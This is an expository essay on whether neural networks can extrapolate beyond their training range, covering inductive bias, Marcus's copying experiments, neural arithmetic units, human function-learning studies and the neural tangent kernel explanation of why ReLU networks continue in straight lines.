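# Whether neural networks can extrapolate beyond their training range, and what inductive biases have to do with it

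## What extrapolation is, and why training data cannot settle it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers collect examples that each pair an input with the right output, then run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of those examples, such as a number larger than any in the training set or a storm stronger than any on record. Networks that fit their examples almost perfectly often make large errors on such inputs. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the usual remedy of more data and larger networks can help.

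Much of the disagreement is about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data.

### Fitting a function to examples

A neural network computes a function f, and training fits f to example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) by lowering the average error, often the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the small change to all the weights that would lower the error fastest and makes that change.

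The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With one input and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), the whole network is

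f(x) = d + c₁·max(0, a₁x + b₁) + … + cₖ·max(0, aₖx + bₖ).

Each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the network's graph, where its weighted sum crosses zero, so the graph is made of connected straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units on y = x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly moved the bends to better places.

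The training range, or support, is the region of possible inputs that the training examples come from. Interpolation is prediction inside it and extrapolation is prediction outside it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures extrapolation error as the average gap between the network's outputs and the true ones, over inputs in the domain but outside the support. A network extrapolates well if that average is small.

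The outside can be in the middle. Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*, a guide for a newsgroup on neural networks, warned that large holes in the training data may also demand extrapolation, which he called "notoriously unreliable". On this view a network trained on temperatures from 0 to 10 and from 20 to 30 degrees extrapolates at 15. (Some researchers count only inputs outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, and for them 15 degrees is interpolation.)

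Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a broader label than extrapolation. It covers any test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs, whether or not they fall outside the training range. If the training days were mostly mild and the test days are mostly hot, the test is OOD, but it requires extrapolation only on days hotter than any in the training set.

### What universal approximation covers

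Neural networks can fit almost any function. For any continuous function g on a closed, bounded region K of the input space, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network f with one hidden layer such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x in K, though the network may have to be very wide. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the first well-known versions of this theorem in 1989. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) sets out, the theorem holds for exactly those activation functions that are not polynomials, which include ReLU.

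This universal approximation theorem shows that suitable weights exist. It does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them, and it does not cover any point outside K. A better proof would not remove the restriction to a bounded region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that approximation on the whole space usually requires restricting how the function grows or decays. The ReLU formula above shows why. Its graph is a straight line after the last bend, so the gap between it and y = x² eventually grows without limit.

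For any larger K, some network fits well there too. But examples from the old region do not determine whether training finds that network or one of the many others that fit those examples equally well.

### Why the examples leave the continuation open

How many others? Suppose f passes through all n examples. Then so does

f(x) + c·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)⋯(x − xₙ)

for every number c, because at each example one of the factors is zero. Take three examples on the line y = x, at 1, 2 and 3, and let c be 0.01. Between 1 and 3 the rival curve stays within 0.004 of the line. At x = 10 the line has reached 10 and the rival 15.04; at x = 100 the rival is above 9,500. A fourth example at x = 4 would rule this rival out, and would let in another with one more factor.

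Even complete knowledge of the function between 1 and 3 would not determine its values beyond 3. Adding one ReLU unit, c·max(0, x − 3), leaves the function unchanged up to 3 and changes its slope by c beyond 3, where c can be any number.

Practitioners usually check a network by testing it on held-out examples, but this cannot settle how it extrapolates if those examples come from the training range. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for two candidate functions whose typical (root-mean-square) difference inside the range is ε, given n examples with random noise of standard deviation σ. For any test that chooses between the two, at least one candidate will be chosen with probability at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ) when it is the true function, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 examples, noise of 0.1 and a difference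 of 0.001, the bound is 52%, about the same as guessing.

One of their experiments shows what fills the gap. The curves x² and 4^(x−1) agree at x = 1 and at x = 2 and never differ by more than 0.27 in between, but at x = 10 they stand at 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues took noisy examples between 1 and 2 and fitted a straight line to them. In one version they first took logarithms of both x and y, which makes any power of x a straight line. In the other they took the logarithm of y alone, which does the same for exponentials. With both logarithms, examples *from the exponential* still continued as x², with an average error of 5.6% between 2 and 10. With only y on a logarithmic scale, examples from x² continued as the exponential, with an error of 13.5%. So the choice of scale decided the continuation and the source of the data barely mattered. (With enough examples between 1 and 2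 one could tell these particular curves apart. Closer rivals always remain, such as the cubic above with a smaller c.)

Tom Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) argues that a learner that relies only on agreement with its examples has no basis for predicting the output for a new input, because the rules that fit the examples disagree about every other input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the disagreement in a small case where inputs and outputs are both whole numbers from 0 to 18. After three examples, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) still fit, and for any fourth input exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. To make a prediction, the learner must prefer some of these functions to others, and that preference has to come from something other than the examples.

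Wolpert (1996) proved a related result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many target functions on which the first has lower expected error outside the training set as there are on which the second does. This "no free lunch" theorem gives every possible target function equal weight, and Wolpert warned in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) against reading it as a claim that real problems are distributed that way.

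Every network that predicts anything therefore has an inductive bias, whether or not anyone chose it. There are several places for it to sit:

- The input representation. A feature map transforms the input before it reaches the network, as the logarithms did above. Replacing x by (sin x, cos x) is another.

- The architecture, meaning which units connect to which and how. A convolutional network, long the standard design for pictures, applies the same small filters at every position, which builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right.

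- The activation function. ReLU units assemble straight pieces and cosine units assemble waves.

- The training procedure. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples, and gradient descent favours some of them over others. Researchers call this the implicit bias, and Xu and colleagues build their whole account of extrapolation on it.

- The training data. This may sound odd after the argument above, but engineers can add data from beyond the examples at hand. They can train the network on some larger collection first, or add mirrored copies of pictures under the same labels and so convey that left and right do not matter.

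### The argument of "The Extrapolation Problem"

Nobody disputes that some bias is necessary. The quarrel is over whether today's networks have a bad one, and whether more data would mend it. A blunt statement of the pessimistic view is *The Extrapolation Problem*, a short essay that a writer under the name lsusr posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 October 2021. lsusr had already predicted, in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, that neural networks use data too inefficiently to beat the human brain in every domain, however far companies scale them up. The essay offers a reason, which runs roughly like this:

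1. Today's networks need far more data than a person does to learn a pattern.

2. Any training set is confined to a bounded region of the possible inputs.

3. Networks do well inside that region and break down outside it, even where a person who looks at the same points sees the pattern at once.

4. More data widens the region. It does nothing for the network's ability to go beyond the edge.

5. So the appetite for data and the failure outside the training range are probably one problem. The cause lies in the learning algorithm, and neither data nor computing power will remove it.

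lsusr concluded that a fundamentally different algorithm in place of the MLP could upend the AI industry, proposed neural ordinary differential equations (networks that learn a rate of change) as a better extrapolator, and offered a test that would refute the prediction: a GPT model that could design a transistor from data no later than 1930.

Step 4 is right about data on its own, but it is right about every learner, people included. No one gets past the edge of the examples without an assumption. The person in step 3 who sees the pattern at once has brought one along. The claim that does the work is therefore that the assumptions built into current networks are worse than ours, and lsusr said as much in the comments: the popular networks "have bad priors". (A prior is a set of expectations held before the data come in.)

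Step 5 is less certain, since lsusr offers it as an opinion and it does not follow necessarily from the earlier steps, but there is a decent argument for it. A learner that already expects a straight line needs only two examples, while one without that expectation needs examples wherever the function might bend. Rocha and colleagues quantify this for networks made of straight pieces. To keep the error below ε, each piece can be only about √ε wide along every input, so with d inputs the network needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces and enough examples to place them. For an error of 0.01, that is about ten pieces with one input and about a million with six. A learner that had the true rule would not need so many pieces or examples, and it would also extrapolate.

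That is a worst case, for functions whose only exploitable structure is a limit on how sharply they curve. An inductive bias can also reduce the data needed inside the training range without giving the right continuation outside it. The filters of a convolutional network, for example, help it learn from fewer pictures but don't help it with pictures far brighter than any in training. We can learn how often this happens only by looking at particular cases.

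### Two replies from the comments

One commenter objected that networks are universal approximators, so a large enough network could approximate an "extrapolate" function that takes in partial data and returns the right continuation. A commenter who identified as a machine-learning professor disagreed, noting that the theorem assumes a bounded domain and so is basically about interpolation. Another added that universal approximation has to hold for all functions, while extrapolating means guessing a specific one.

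Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computation, so if extrapolation is computable, some transformer can do it. This is a fair objection to the claim that neural networks can never extrapolate, but it shows only that a suitable network exists, and training still has to find it. That network would take whole data sets as input, and the data sets used to train it would have a limited range too. Universal approximation doesn't help either side much.

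The same commenter's better objection is that neural networks can extrapolate, because extrapolation means starting with good priors, or expectations about the kinds of data one is likely to meet, and updating them on the data before continuing from there. lsusr asked whether the claim was that large networks have good priors or that they can learn them. The commenter replied that they learn them in pretraining, when a network absorbs a great deal of data from a domain before anyone sets it a particular task. As evidence, the commenter pointed to transformers, which have no built-in preference for relating neighbouring pixels but still compete with highly tuned convolutional networks on images. A different commenter added that people find the essay's curves easy because they are already familiar with sines and spirals.

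Ebtekar and colleagues show that learned priors cannot be the whole answer. Learning what to expect from past problems is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies. Past problems determine nothing about the next one unless the learner already assumes some resemblance. This is equally true of human experience and evolution, yet both evidently got started somehow. The argument doesn't rule out the empirical claim that enough varied data will give a network expectations that hold beyond the range of its current task.

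lsusr's essay is about data hunger. A broader version of the claim blames the failure to extrapolate for two other familiar complaints about deep learning as well, and each of the three can be put as a question to particular cases:

- Brittleness. When a network that has worked well suddenly produces nonsense, had the input left the training range, and was the network's way of continuing past the edge to blame?

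- Hunger for data. Does the bias that repairs extrapolation also cut the number of examples the network needs, or do the two improve separately?

- Poor robustness. When accuracy drops because the pictures come from a new camera or the patients from a new hospital, have the inputs left the training range at all, or has only their distribution changed?

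## Copying a number: what networks and people do outside the examples

The simplest rule a network can learn is to copy its input. Copying takes no arithmetic and has no special cases, so if a network copies well inside its training range and badly outside it, the rule's difficulty cannot be the reason. Psychologists and AI researchers have both used copying to argue that people go beyond their examples in a way that networks do not.

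### Even numbers only

Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained MLPs to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten hidden units, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned to copy them. Marcus trained another on only the 512 even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary. Given 1111111111, this network returned 1111111110. It still did not copy odd numbers when Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples.

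The rules "copy all ten digits" and "copy nine digits, then write 0" fit the 512 examples equally well. Marcus granted this and called the network's response "a perfectly reasonable induction", but objected that people make a different one. Adults who looked at a five-digit version of the problem consistently expected 11111 to give 11111, though Marcus describes this as informal testing and gives no numbers.

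Marcus calls the region that the examples cover the training space. An input is inside it if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training. With binary features, the training space is the smallest box around the examples, which can be larger than their convex hull. For instance, the examples 101 and 011 put 111 inside the training space, although no weighted average of the two gives 111. Odd numbers are outside both the training space and the convex hull, because the tenth digit of every example was 0.

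### Why the tenth output stays at zero

These networks learn by back-propagation, the standard way of working out the weight changes for gradient descent. For a connection that leads into an output unit,

change in weight = η · a · (t − o) · o · (1 − o),

where a is the activation of the unit at the other end of the connection, o is the output unit's present value, t is the correct value and η is a small constant, the learning rate. The units use an S-shaped activation function, so a and o always lie between 0 and 1.

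For the tenth output unit, the target t is 0 in every example. The factor (t − o) is then always negative and the other factors are positive, so every example lowers every weight that leads into the unit. If o is 0.5, a is 0.6 and η is 0.1, the weight drops by 0.0075. The weights keep dropping, more and more slowly, until the unit's value is close to 0 whichever hidden units are active. Half of the even numbers have a 1 in ninth place, so some examples raise the ninth output unit's weights and others lower them, until its value follows the ninth input.

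Training the ninth output unit does not train the tenth, because the formula for updating the tenth unit's weights uses that unit's own value and target, not the ninth's. The two units share the hidden layer, but the weights from that layer to each unit are learned separately. Weights from the tenth input unit change in proportion to its activation, which is 0 in every training example, so they keep their random initial values. A 1 in that position at test time therefore changes the hidden units at random, but the tenth output still stays near 0.

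Training on more even numbers would only push the weights further down. Marcus also trained the network to copy all 1,024 numbers, odd ones included, and then to reverse strings of digits (11001 becomes 10011) using only even numbers. It did not reverse odd numbers correctly, so its practice at copying the tenth digit did not carry over to reversing.

The same thing happened with words. Marcus trained a recurrent network to read sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" one word at a time and predict the next word. After "a blicket is a", the network did not predict "blicket". Each word had its own unit, and training had never required the unit for "blicket" to switch on. Marcus argues that training on 999 words in this pattern would not help with the thousandth.

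Jeffrey Elman, who had designed that type of network, replied with a case where it did generalize. Marcus answered that Elman's function was not one-to-one and that the test stayed inside the training space. That seems right, but it narrows his claim. The argument applies to rules in which every new input has its own new output, and to networks that learn the weights for each output separately.

A designer can change either condition. A network that applied one small copying unit at every position, as a convolutional network applies its filters, would learn the rule from the nine digits that vary and apply it to the tenth. Marcus says that the boundary of the training space also depends on how the designer represents the input. Present-day language models complete the blicket sentence easily, partly because they build rare words from familiar pieces, so a new word need not involve a new unit.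 Rocha and colleagues restate Marcus's limit for current networks, but their known counterexamples include a network that applies a relation to items absent from its training data.

### One unit for the whole number

A network can receive a number as a single quantity, such as 3.7, on one input unit. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the book *The Algebraic Mind*, says that such a network can copy any number if its output is simply a weight times the input. A few examples are enough to set that one weight to 1, and the same weight applies to every number. The condition on the output matters because practical networks put nonlinear hidden layers between input and output.

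In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), Trask, Hill and colleagues trained networks to copy numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. Each network had one input, three hidden layers of eight units and one output. The team trained 100 networks for each of 15 choices of activation function, including none at all. A network that always gave 0 would have an average absolute error of about 500 on this test.

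| Activation function | How it treats large inputs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | levels off at −1 and 1 | 493.65 |
| sigmoid | levels off at 0 and 1 | 493.15 |
| ELU | straight above zero, levels off below | 142.83 |
| ReLU | straight above zero, flat below | 83.63 |
| PReLU | straight on both sides, with a learned slope below zero | 14.66 |
| none | straight everywhere | under 0.0001 |

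The tanh networks' average error is close to that of a network that copies perfectly between −5 and 5 but gives 5 for every larger number and −5 for every smaller one, which would be about 495. Tanh units level off, so they cannot produce outputs much larger than those they produced in training, and the copy stops growing near the edge of the training range. The outputs of ReLU networks keep growing in a straight line, but the slope is somewhat off. The networks with no activation function, which could learn only straight lines, copied almost perfectly. With the same examples and training procedure, the choice of activation function changed the error from nearly 500 to nearly zero.

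### Building arithmetic into the network

Trask and colleagues wanted a component that extrapolates like the straight-line network but can do more. Ordinary weights can be slightly wrong and still produce only small errors inside the training range. A weight of 0.99 instead of 1 gives an error of 0.05 for an input of 5, which training may never remove, and an error of 10 for an input of 1,000. Repeating a step compounds the error, so a running total that shrinks by 0.1% at each step loses almost two thirds of its first entry after a thousand steps.

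Their Neural Accumulator (NAC) therefore pushes its weights towards −1, 0 and 1. It computes

a = Wx, with W = tanh(Ŵ) · σ(M̂),

where x is the list of inputs, and Ŵ and M̂ are tables of ordinary weights that gradient descent can adjust freely. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, and σ, the sigmoid, runs from 0 to 1 and does the same. Their product is close to 0 wherever σ is close to 0, and close to −1 or 1 when both functions are near their ends. Each output is then a sum or difference of some of the inputs, with no rescaling, and a sum is the same operation for large numbers as for small ones.

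The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU) adds multiplication by working with logarithms, since adding logarithms multiplies the numbers:

m = exp(W · log(|x| + ε)), y = g · a + (1 − g) · m, with g = σ(Gx).

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero, and g is a learned switch between adding and multiplying. With weights of 1 and 1, inputs of 3 and 4 give exp(log 3 + log 4) = 12. Weights of 1 and −1 divide the first input by the second, and a weight of 0.5 gives an input's square root.

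In the basic test, each example was a list of 100 numbers. The target combined the sums of two fixed parts of the list, and the extrapolation examples contained sums or results larger than any in training. On a scale where an untrained network scores 100 and a perfect one 0, the NALU scored 0.0 outside the training range on addition, subtraction, multiplication and squares, and 0.7 on division. A network with ReLU units scored 0.0 on addition, 14.5 on subtraction, 5.0 on multiplication, 12.2 on squares and 17.5 on division. Addition needs no special unit because a sum is already a straight-line rule. All the networks had hidden layers of two units, which is just enough for a NALU but very small for the other networks.

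The gap between the neural accumulator (NAC) and standard networks was wider on long sequences. Trask and colleagues trained networks to count handwritten digits in series of ten pictures and tested them on series of a thousand. The LSTM, a standard recurrent network, was off by 198.5 on average and the NAC by 3.3. They also trained agents in a small game to reach a square at exactly the time given by a number from 5 to 12. For larger numbers, the standard agent still arrived at time 12, much as a tanh network's output levels off near 5. An agent with a NAC arrived on time for numbers up to 19 but never arrived for numbers above 20.

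In one test, networks had to learn from 169 examples between 0 and 1,000 how to turn phrases such as "five hundred and fifteen" into numbers. On other numbers in the same range, an LSTM was off by 29.4 on average, and an LSTM that fed into a NALU by 0.41. So the bias that helps outside the training range also helped the network learn from few examples within it. An LSTM that fed into a NAC did worse than the plain one, with an average error of 114.3, presumably because reading "five hundred" requires multiplication and the NAC can only add and subtract.

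Later researchers found the units hard to train. Andreas Madsen and Alexander Rosenberg Johansen, in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019), summarized 4,800 experiments and found that training did not consistently reach a correct solution, particularly for multiplication. Schlör, Ring and Hotho, in *iNALU* (2020), reported unstable training in deeper networks and an inability to multiply or divide negative numbers. The formulas explain some of this. Multiplication uses |x|, which discards the sign, so −3 times 4 comes out as 12. The function that sets each weight is flat near 0 and 1, where gradient descent hardly moves the weight, so it can get stuck at the wrong value. In Trask and colleagues' own tests of division over long sequences, the NALU did at least about ten times worse than an untrained network.

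The NALU can represent exact arithmetic, and when training finds the right weights, it extrapolates by orders of magnitude. As with universal approximation, being able to represent a function doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights for it.

### What people do with a line, a curve and a wave

Marcus's argument compares networks with people, and psychologists have measured how people extrapolate. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students learn how an invented substance affects arousal. On each trial a student saw a bar whose length showed the dose, set a second bar to the predicted arousal, and then learned the correct answer. Doses could range from 0 to 100, but the 200 training trials used only doses from 30 to 70. The true relation was a straight line (y = 2.2x + 30), an exponential curve or a hump (y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12). The students then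 made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 each inside, below and above the training range.

By the end of training the students' average error was 2.4 on a scale of 250, and on new doses inside the range it was 3.2. Outside the range, their answers went well beyond any they had learned, on average in the right direction, but with consistent errors. They undershot the straight line at both ends and overshot the two curves.

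The hump, the most informative case, falls almost to zero at both ends of the scale. The 29 students who extrapolated on both sides gave average answers of about 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line from the edge of the training range, with the hump's slope there, would reach about 77. So the average student had learned the curve accurately but continued it roughly as a straight line, although a few followed the curve closely. Of the other seven students, five extrapolated only on the low side, and two did not extrapolate at all but repeated answers they already knew, as a tanh network does.

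The students trained on 8, 20 or 50 different doses from the same range, with the total number of trials held constant. The number of different doses had no reliable effect on their extrapolation beyond that range.

DeLosh and colleagues tried to reproduce these answers with four models. One was a simple network with a unit for every possible dose and a unit for every possible response, much like the networks in Marcus's argument. It fitted the training range and barely extrapolated. Two models that learned an explicit formula did not reproduce the students' pattern of errors either. The best match came from a hybrid that recalls the response to the most similar training dose and corrects it along a straight line:

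response = Y₀ + slope · (x − X₀),

where X₀ is the recalled dose, Y₀ is its response, and the slope comes from the examples on either side. This is memory plus a straight line, which is a long way from grasping the rule.

Researchers in Louisiana tested how strongly people prefer straight lines by arranging 288 students in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned 50 pairs of bar lengths and then gave answers for 50 lengths. Those answers became the next student's training examples, and so on down the chain. The chains started from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Whatever the starting relation, most chains ended on a rising straight line (28 of the 32), and three ended on a falling line. The lengths covered the same range throughout, so the experiment did not test extrapolation, but it showed which relation students tend to favor when the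 examples leave room for a preference.

People extrapolate waves less accurately than lines, but much depends on whether they have to remember the training points. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, had 322 people learn 40 points on a line, a quadratic curve or a wave, and then predict 40 more beyond them. The average error, on a vertical scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for the line, 0.14 for the quadratic and 0.24 for the wave. Averaged over the three functions, the error was 0.10 for people who could see all their training points on a plot, and 0.19 both for people whose points vanished after each answer and for people who worked with bars. Many people who could see the points continued the wave.

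People who had to rely on memory tended to continue the experiment's straight line as y = x, although the line rose by 0.7 for each step of 1. Byun likewise found in a doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, that people returned to their prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well.

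### What is left of the contrast

These results contradict the simple claim that people extrapolate and networks do not. On the straight line the students were less accurate than a network with no activation function would be, and on the hump they did roughly what a straight-line rule does. Copying is also the task that most favors people in this comparison, because y = x is the answer they give when they have little else to go on. That answer was wrong for the line that rose by 0.7. Copying a string of digits and matching the lengths of two bars are different tasks, so the preference behind them may not be the same. People also don't always generalize freely. Marcus describes an experiment in which people adjusted their pointing to altered feedback at one or two locations, and the adjustment faded quickly with distance from those locations.

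People do seem able to extrapolate more kinds of rule than a single network can. Trask and colleagues had to choose an activation function or build a unit for each kind. León Villagrá and colleagues' volunteers had no special preparation for waves, yet many continued one when they could see it. The researchers modelled this as a ranking of possible functions, in which a rising line starts out 800 times as likely as a wave but enough data can reverse the order. With all 40 points, the model continued the wave much as people did. It matched them less well on the quadratic, which it continued as a straight line, while people who could see the points curved upwards. A learner like this can give up a strong bias, which a tanh network cannot do beyond its training range.

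It is unclear where the ranking comes from. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", and the infants then listened differently to new syllables depending on whether they followed the pattern. This suggests that people recognize sameness early, and the preference for rising lines among students in the function experiments may begin just as early. The students may also have learned it from about twenty years of experience in which pressing harder on things usually moved them further.

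## Fitting a curve: why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Copying a number means computing y = x, which is a straight line. ReLU networks can represent that line, though the ones Trask and colleagues tested learned a slightly wrong slope. Curves are harder for them. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns y = x² from examples with x between −3 and 3, and is then given x = 6.

The graph of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a hidden unit switches on or off (its weighted sum crosses zero). Adding a second layer gives more pieces, but they are still straight, because the layer only adds up functions made of straight pieces and replaces negative values with zero. Beyond the last bend, no unit switches, so the outermost piece continues in a straight line forever.

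In an idealised case, this piece is tangent to the parabola at x = 3, where the slope is 6, so the network computes 6x − 9 for every larger x.

| x | Network (6x − 9) | Truth (x²) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| 10 | 51 | 100 | 49 |
| 100 | 591 | 10,000 | 9,409 |

The gap is (x − 3)², the square of the distance past the edge of the training range, so it starts small and grows without limit. A trained network will often do a little worse, because its last piece fits part of the curve inside the range, where the slope is below 6. A piece that joined the parabola's points at 2.5 and 3 would have a slope of 5.5 and reach only 25.5 at x = 6.

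### Why the line starts so close to the data

The network's formula guarantees a straight line only after the last bend, which could be anywhere. A wide network has many units that switch on only beyond 3, where no training example constrains the slope they add. The network's behaviour just outside the training range therefore depends on how gradient descent adjusts these units, which Xu and colleagues set out to analyse.

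Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It describes how a training step on one input affects the output at another. Take a single unit, c·max(0, ax + b), at an input where it is on. A small increase in c raises the output by ax + b times that increase. For a the factor is cx, and for b it is c. Every input thus has a list of sensitivities, one for each weight in the network. The kernel of two inputs x and x′ multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Leaving aside the constant d that the network adds at the end, this gives

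K(x, x′) is the sum of (ax + b)(ax′ + b) + c²xx′ + c² over all units that are on at both x and x′.

If K(x, x′) is large, a step that raises the output at x′ also raises it a lot at x. If no unit is on at both inputs, training on x′ does not change the output at x.

In an ordinary network the sensitivities shift as the weights change. In an extremely wide one, with suitably scaled random starting weights and tiny training steps, so many weights share the work that each barely moves, and K stays practically fixed. Training then gives the same result as an older statistical method, kernel regression:

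f(x) = α₁·K(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·K(x, xₙ),

where the α's are the numbers that make f fit all n examples. (This leaves out the network's output before training, which is zero on average.) The same f is also the function that fits the examples with the smallest possible coefficients on the kernel's features. This is an implicit bias that one can write down exactly, and it determines the output at every input, including those far outside the training range.

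Xu and colleagues used it to prove their Theorem 1, which concerns the slope of the network's output between distances t and t + h from the origin, along any direction v. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in the regime just described, this slope approaches a constant as t grows, and it comes within ε of that constant once t is of order 1/ε.

The formula for K shows why the proof works. K and f are both straight lines in x as long as no unit switches on or off. Only units that switch far from the origin can still bend the output, and these are rare. With one input and weights from the standard normal distribution, about 10% of units have their bend above x = 3, 3.2% above 10 and 0.3% above 100, so the share above t falls in proportion to 1/t. The share that switches between t and t + h is of order h/(t(t + h)), and the effect of those units on the slope is of order t/h. The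 product of the two is of order 1/(t + h), which shrinks to zero as t grows.

The theorem does not follow from the fact that a finite network runs out of bends, because an infinitely wide network has no last bend. The theorem also does not determine the slope, which depends on the training examples and the direction, and 6x − 9 remains an idealisation.

A related result suggests why the straightening begins near the edge. Jin and Montúfar (2020) showed in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* that a wide ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer fits the examples while keeping a weighted total of the squared second derivative as small as possible. The second derivative measures how sharply a curve bends, so a bend past the last example would add to the total without improving the fit.

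Xu and colleagues also measured the straightening in real networks, across more than 2,000 combinations of target, training range, depth, width and training settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions and collected about 100 outputs along each one, starting at the edge of the training range and extending ten times its radius beyond that. They then fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction. R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. The parabola itself would have an R² of about 0.96 over the same stretch, so 0.99 is less demanding than it sounds, but it does separate the networks' outputs from a parabola.

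The networks therefore failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They could continue a sum of absolute values, which is straight along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. Rocha and colleagues emphasize the absolute value as a control. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and they write that it extrapolates with essentially no error if the corner at zero lies inside the training range. They conclude that the network must be able to represent the target and that the examples must reveal all of its bends, so a network that has seen three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not continue the other forty-seven. Xu and colleagues' plots show that training must also find the right weights, as with the arithmetic units in the copying tests. One of their networks continued |x| correctly, but another, trained with different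 settings on a range that included the corner, did not.

### Straight targets need examples in every direction

Even if the target is a straight line, or a flat plane when there are several inputs, the network's straight continuation matches it only when the training examples surround the origin.

We can see why by leaving out the constants b. A unit with a positive a is then on only for positive x, and a unit with a negative a only for negative x. Examples of y = x at positive x train only the units with positive a. The others keep their starting weights, so for negative x the output stays around zero instead of following the line. A linear model does not have this problem because it has a single slope for both sides. The ReLU network can represent more functions, so it needs examples on both sides of zero to learn this one.

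Xu and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a minimal set of examples from which an infinitely wide network recovers a linear target exactly, everywhere. For d inputs, the 2d examples are d perpendicular points and their opposites. With two inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough. The team checked this with the kernel formula on 100 randomly rotated sets of such points, and the error was zero up to computer rounding.

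Real data sets aren't arranged this neatly, but Theorem 2 gives a looser condition. The training range must include a connected region with at least one point in every direction from the origin, such as a square around it. If it does, the network converges to the linear target over the whole input space as the number of examples grows.

In experiments with ordinary networks, the error far outside the training range was small when the examples covered all directions. It was much larger when the researchers allowed only positive or only negative values for some inputs, or held one input at 0.1 throughout training. They suggest this is one reason coincidences in the data cause errors. If camels appear only in deserts, the examples never cover the direction that combines a camel with a meadow.

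The ReLU copying networks in the last section met the condition, since their examples ran from −5 to 5, but still got the slope wrong. The theorem describes infinitely wide networks with unlimited examples, so it guarantees nothing for these networks, which had only eight units in each layer. Although the theorem is about straight targets, Xu and colleagues use it to explain why some networks can handle larger graphs than any in training.

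### Other activation functions

How a network continues a curve depends on its activation function, and Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when this function resembles the target. Tanh networks trained between −100 and 100 continued a tanh target out to 200 but failed on the other targets. To continue the tanh curve, they needed a training range wide enough to show it levelling off.

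Networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input, trained on quadratic targets between −1 and 1, extrapolated well out to 5. Networks with three such layers did not. Squaring three times produces eighth powers, and a small leftover term that is harmless inside the training range can dominate outside it. For example, 0.001·x⁸ is only 0.001 at x = 1 but about 391 at x = 5, where x² is 25. Cosine units could continue a cosine, but they were so hard to train that the experiments used only one or two inputs.

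Today's transformers mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, which multiplies x by Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. A single GELU unit is close to x for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but a network of them can grow on both sides. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 GELU units on y = x² between −3 and 3, and its output grew in both directions, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000.

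A network can grow in both directions because it combines units that grow to the right with units that grow to the left. In this one, 34 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, and 30 had negative weights and grew to the left. The simplest such pair, GELU(x) + GELU(−x), approaches |x| in both directions. Across widths from 4 to 128 units, 14 of 15 trained networks grew on both sides. The exception fit poorly, and all its input weights were positive.

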